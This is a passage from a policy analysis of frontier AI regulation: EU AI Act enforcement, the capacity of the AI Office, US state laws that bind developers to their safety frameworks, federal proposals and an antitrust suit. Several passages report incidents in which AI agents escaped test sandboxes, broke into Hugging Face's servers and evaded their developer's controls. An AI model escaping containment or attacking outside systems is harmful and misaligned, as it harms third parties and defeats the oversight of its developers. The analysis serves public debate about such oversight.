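The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the law covers models that escape. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A model that attacks a real company is certainly operating in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as something a company does deliberately to gather data about a system, and neither company meant its models to leave the laboratory.

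People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites a stronger view, held by some lawyers, that a company intending to sell a model in the EU must comply from the start of development, and that only enforcement has to wait for the release. On that view, a company could not excuse poor containment on the grounds that the model was unfinished. This argument would be harder to apply to a model that the company never meant to release.

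The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in where attackers steal data but damage nothing physical may not qualify. The Commission's guidelines and the code both extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court.

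OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but it is less clear how promptly it did so. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The Institute for Law & AI adds that OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May 2026, in which its agents flooded a public software registry with packages. The company has not said whether it told the Office about the Australian health portal. It may have believed that the law did not require a report, and that possibility is a good reason to make the law clearer.

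The Institute for Law & AI recommends that the Commission confirm that attacks by a model must be reported, clarify whether near misses must be too, and extend reporting to internal models that have substantial effects in the EU. Frontier developers now use their most capable models internally for long periods before release, so a duty that begins only when a model goes on sale will not cover some of the most dangerous months. The institute also suggests protecting companies that report from penalties, as aviation regulators do.

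### Who can check what companies declare?

The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Other counts are similar. A Commission official told Soares that 38 of the AI Office's 145 staff worked in its safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. Virkkunen said the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

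If the evaluation unit divided its time equally among the companies that received requests, each company would get about one person. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the organisation that scored the companies' frameworks, advises the Office to focus instead on the few developers with the most capable models. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a policy group, thinks the team that supervises general-purpose models needs at least 160 people by 2030.

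A small staff has to take most of what companies tell it on trust. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Each company reports the computing power used to train its model, which normally determines whether Article 55 applies. It also runs most of the tests and reports the results. The letter's signatories want the EU to be able to verify both the computing figures and the test results. Braithwaite's medical director could check how many animals had left the store, and an AI regulator might similarly check electricity bills or a computing cluster's logs.

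The obvious remedy is for the Office to use its power to evaluate models directly, which it has not yet done. Evaluations are hard work for 36 people, although the Office can hire outsiders. It has also opened a confidential channel where people who work with developers can report violations. The channel costs little and may reveal things that no test would.

### Pressure from Washington

In April 2025, before the code was finished, the American government wrote to the Commission to object to it. The government also complains more broadly that European digital rules single out American companies. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law in 2026, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

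A threat of this kind gives the Commission more to lose by carrying out its own. In Australia, eSafety decides whether to seek a penalty and ministers deal with the trade consequences, but the Commission both enforces the AI Act and negotiates trade for the whole EU. Washington can therefore ask the Commission to be lenient with OpenAI in return for lower tariffs on cars. Developers will consider this when they estimate how likely a fine is.

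The pressure may ease. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported in November that EU leaders saw a better chance of a global AI agreement after Democrats won both houses of Congress. The incidents have also given the Commission a stronger case than it usually has against an American technology company, because OpenAI's models attacked another American company, Hugging Face.

### Dialogue or escalation

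The European Commission argues for starting with technical discussions and using formal powers where discussion is not enough. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these discussions a "first tool of choice" and says the Commission would continue and perhaps intensify them after August 2026. During the first year, the discussions let officials clarify the rules and encourage companies to improve how they assess and reduce risks.

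There are good reasons for this approach. Testing methods are immature, and officials learn more from engineers who are willing to talk than from lawyers who answer only the exact question. Short and Toffel's study of American factories also supports close, regular contact over explicit threats. Courts will take a penalty more seriously if the Commission has first tried to resolve the problem.

The open letter asks the Commission to be firmer and follow its requests with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The Future Society, the French group CeSIA and Pour Demain organised the letter, and two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them. An earlier letter, in July, had asked the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation was behind the July letter, expected the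 AI Office's first three to six months of enforcement, a period ending by early February 2027, to set the tone for years.

Baldwin and Black's objection to the pyramid, that regulators should not escalate slowly when a single failure could be disastrous, supports the letter. The incidents of 2026 were not disasters, but they showed that two leading developers could not contain their own models, and voluntary answers about the incidents did not satisfy the regulator. That meets the Commission's test for moving beyond discussion.

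A fine need not come next, because a penalty decided before the scope of the Act is clear might fail in court, and Washington would probably retaliate whether or not it did. An evaluation would be less provocative and would produce information the Office lacks, such as whether the two companies' test environments are now secure. If the evaluation found problems, the Commission could accept binding commitments, for instance on containment or on reporting every escape within five days. Precise commitments would turn a promise in a company's framework into a legal obligation, possibly well before 2028. Christoph warns that accepting vague assurances at this stage would teach developers that the Office does not want a confrontation.

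## American laws that bind developers to their own safety frameworks

Three American states have made safety frameworks, previously voluntary, a legal duty for large developers. Each developer still writes its own framework, as the Seoul signatories did, but a state can now fine it for breaking what it wrote. This is an unusually pure form of meta-regulation, because the states regulate how a company manages its risks and leave nearly all of the framework's content to the company. The laws lack a backstop, since none of them clearly lets an official reject a weak framework and impose a better one.

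### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill by Wiener in 2024. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he signed SB 53 only after lawmakers softened it to overcome industry pressure.

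The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework describing their approach to ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

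The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether it follows its framework. Employees who manage the risks can report a danger or a breach to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate against them.

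New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment making them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), drops the ban and repeats most of California's wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

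Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out its requirement that developers hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other states has. The Illinois details in the table come from the engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), and the start dates come from *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

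| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| What they publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with a framework that goes into detail | The same as California, and an audit report |
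| Must they follow their own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

In all three states, a company has 24 hours to report an incident that puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Smaller companies that train frontier models must report incidents too, but the penalty clauses cover only large developers.

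Illinois lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer could hardly give up all three states, though it could leave Australia at little cost. It is more likely to escape these laws by training a model with less computing power than the threshold they set. Better methods may eventually let such a model match today's frontier. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting in January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

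### A vague framework that the company keeps

Suppose a developer publishes a four-page framework. In it, the developer promises to consider catastrophic risks before each release, using whatever methods senior staff judge appropriate, and to add safeguards in proportion to the risks they find. The threshold is "a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass harm", with no indication of how to measure it. Before the developer releases a powerful new model, two executives meet for an hour, record that they see no such increase, and approve the release.

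California's attorney general could check whether the four pages cover all ten matters, and could sue if they left one out. If the pages covered all ten, even thinly, the company would probably have met its duty to publish, and it did not break its framework because it followed its own procedure. The attorney general would then have a case only if someone had made a misleading statement, such as that the company had tested the model thoroughly. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft acknowledged that the bill set no particular standards for these plans.

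New York's attorney general would have a slightly better case, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each matter. Winning might force the company to write a longer framework, but not a stricter one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules to implement the Act. It could require companies to submit their frameworks, and might also define "in detail". A rule that set an acceptable level of risk would be much easier to challenge, because the Act contains no such level for the office to implement.

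In Illinois, an auditor would find the record of the one-hour meeting and would have to assess the company's internal controls in detail. The company would then have to publish the report, with redactions. This could embarrass the company, which the other two laws would not do. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards, and the auditor could truthfully report that this developer had complied with its own.

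A more careful developer would be in a worse legal position. If it had promised not to release any model that scored above 20% on a named test of biological weapons skills, and then released one that scored 25%, all three states could sue it once their laws were in force. The laws therefore give companies some reason to promise less. They also let a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The wording appears to allow a company to loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the change and its justification four weeks later.

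The low penalties give developers less reason to write vague frameworks, but they also weaken the deterrent. With a $1 million fine and a one-in-two chance of being caught, a company has a financial reason to keep a promise only if doing so costs less than $500,000. Even the smallest company subject to the full duties takes in nearly $10 million a week, so delaying a major release for a few days could easily cost it more than that. Bad publicity and other lawsuits probably worry developers more than the fine.

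In May 2026, Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE amendment, introduced a bill that would require the new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 and review those standards every year (New York State Senate, 2026). The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". This would be a true backstop, and the four-page framework would almost certainly fail to meet it. Another of his Senate bills covers outside verification that developers follow their frameworks, much as in Illinois. That would help catch developers who break their commitments, but it would not make weak frameworks stronger.

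### Factories that had to write plans

The best evidence on whether such duties work comes from environmental law. Fourteen American states passed laws, mostly around 1990, that made factories study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. In Massachusetts, a state-certified planner had to approve each factory's plan, but the factory did not have to carry it out.

Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect. The data covered about 31,000 factories. Toxic releases from factories that had to plan fell by roughly 30% relative to the others, and these factories were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution. The effect lasted about six years and then faded.

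That is a large effect for a law that mostly requires paperwork. However, the factories reported the figures themselves, and a plant that used less than a set amount of a chemical did not have to report it. Bennear later estimated that up to 40% of the apparent fall in Massachusetts could reflect plants dropping below this threshold. The real benefit may therefore have been smaller than 30%, though probably not zero.

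Planning also suited factories better than it suits AI developers. A factory that examines its chemical use often finds waste it can cut to save money, while a developer that examines its model may find a danger that delays the release, and fixing it mostly benefits other people. Factories also had a number to reduce, the pounds of chemicals they released, which outsiders could compare. There is no equivalent figure for the risk from a model, so researchers could not repeat Bennear's study on SB 53.

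Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, whose article gave management-based regulation its name, think the approach works best where firms differ too much for one detailed rule and regulators cannot easily measure results. Frontier AI meets both conditions. But the second also makes the approach hard to supervise, because officials who cannot measure results have to judge the quality of the planning. The state AI laws give them very little basis for that judgement. These laws do go further than the Massachusetts law by requiring companies to follow their plans, which matters if those plans contain any commitments.

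### SB 53 in its first year

The first public accusation under SB 53 led to a dispute over the wording of a developer's framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul frameworks, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The watchdog argued that OpenAI should have clarified this before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

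A more serious gap appeared in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The reporting duty covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm on the scale of a catastrophe, and a few other cases.

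According to KQED, the law also excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running, but the exclusion in the text is narrower. It applies only when a model deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke such deception, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. A prosecutor could have argued that the agents deceived OpenAI when they got around its controls, but would have had to prove that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. New York and Illinois adopted the same definition, so their 72-hour deadline would not have produced a report either. The EU's code, by contrast, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

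Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, pursued OpenAI anyway. He served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and announced a lawsuit on 16 November (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and gave investigators little beyond public material and redacted messages. He also says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

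Two of these allegations, misleading statements and broken policies, closely resemble breaches of SB 53. Californian prosecutors can also use the unfair competition law against a business practice that breaks another statute, so SB 53 may still play a part. But the older laws let Bonta seek a court order to fix the problem, which SB 53 does not. States without a frontier AI law can act in a similar way. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI violated the state's consumer protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A group of states had also demanded that OpenAI stop the testing that led to the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

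These investigations began after a public scandal, although SB 53 was supposed to warn the state earlier. If Bonta's figure is right, California learned of most of the 80 incidents by questioning the company and might otherwise never have learned of them.

The law's effect on frameworks is mixed. Five companies produced fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests the law helped. But SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and the law required only that the company publish its reasons. In the most encouraging case, OpenAI decided in August to pause some internal work on its Astra model, which had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, until stronger security controls were in place. Fortune reported the pause about a month after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so embarrassment over the attack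 could explain the pause as well as the legal duty does.

### Congress and the states

No federal regulator has standing power to impose a safety standard on frontier developers. Much of the argument in Washington has been about whether states should be allowed to regulate them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois passed its own AI law seven months later.

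The main argument for overriding state laws is that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Law firms disagree about how far this applies to frontier safety. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. The laws use nearly identical wording for the most important duties, so the argument is fairly weak here. It would be stronger if states began to set their own minimum standards, as Gounardes wants New York to do.

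On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the bill would not require evaluators of AI models to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, a part that the company conceded was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite.

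The power to block a model gives the draft a kind of backstop, but its stated trigger is very hard to meet. The government would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, probably with evidence that the developer held. A company could run a careless testing programme for years without coming near that point. The critics also had reason to worry about the states, because if Congress overrode SB 53 and replaced it with a power that nobody could use in practice, developers would have fewer obligations than they have now.

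The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is much harsher. It would bar companies from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The government would only have to prove that a company had refused to cooperate, not that there was an imminent danger. This would make the law easy to enforce, but it would also give officials a great deal of control over which models reach the market.

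In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that each developer would still write its own framework, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for it. Government examiners would check both the framework and the company's conduct, the way the Federal Reserve supervises large banks. In an emergency, named officials could halt a model at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, so officials could act before assembling a full case. Federal rules would replace state rules only where they were at least as protective.

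This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, and it would deal directly with the vague framework. Its weakness is that the regulator would need enough experts to write standards and examine every covered company, and even the European Commission does not have that many. ARI also says there is not yet a healthy market in independent verification. If so, Illinois may struggle to find qualified auditors by 2028, and those it finds will depend on fees from the companies they audit.

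### Pressure without published rules

ARI also claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The group names no model, agency or legal power, and cites no source. It is also campaigning for a federal law, which arbitrary holds would help justify. Other accounts describe different federal involvement. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, wrote in October 2026 that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by Trump, and that the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly investigating several developers. OpenAI says that pausing Astra was its own decision. These accounts don't rule out informal holds, but ARI's claim is an allegation until an official or a developer confirms a case.

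If the claim is true, the government has considerable power over developers and is using it inefficiently. Suppose, for illustration, that a hold on a new model would cost a company $100 million. If the government announced that passing a certain safety test would cut the chance of a hold from 30% to 10%, the company would spend up to $20 million to pass. If the criteria were secret and the company thought there was a one-in-four chance that officials cared about that test, it would spend no more than $5 million, and lobbying might be a better use of its money.

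Informal pressure needs no legislation and can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw, and companies cannot design their models to satisfy the letter of a rule they have never seen. Officials who have just learned of a serious flaw may be right to telephone the developer before they write anything down. But the industry learns very little when officials routinely govern releases this way. Inman Grant wrote to Australian associations explaining what each draft code lacked, and five of the eight revised drafts then passed. A company that receives an unexplained refusal cannot make such corrections, and its competitors learn nothing from the refusal.

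Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. A court can review a decision against a published standard, but a developer that depends on officials' goodwill may be afraid to sue. A stated trigger protects companies from the government as well as protecting the public, so developers might prefer a published rule even if it is stricter than the unpublished practice.

### The antitrust suit

Without a government standard, developers could try to agree on one among themselves, but that carries a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026), the subscribers claim that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors.

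American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict trade. Public statements alone are weak evidence of such an agreement, because several executives can hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything. A written code would be easier to challenge, especially if rivals promised not to release models above a certain capability, because a court might see it as a deal to limit output. A safety purpose would not necessarily protect the code. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a professional rule against competitive bidding and rejected the engineers' defence that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

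Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about most safety work. Companies can share test methods or warn each other about a vulnerability at little legal risk, and each can follow its own framework without consulting anyone. The legal danger lies in joint commitments to stop or slow down, which several developers say they would need before pausing. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

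State approval could offer some protection from federal antitrust law. Under *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), private conduct can be exempt from that law if it follows a clearly stated state policy and the state actively supervises it. The three frontier laws probably don't meet this test. They require each developer to explain how it uses the industry's "consensus" best practices, but no official approves that consensus or supervises how companies reach it. Companies would have a much better defence if an agency had the power to review a joint code and reject it.
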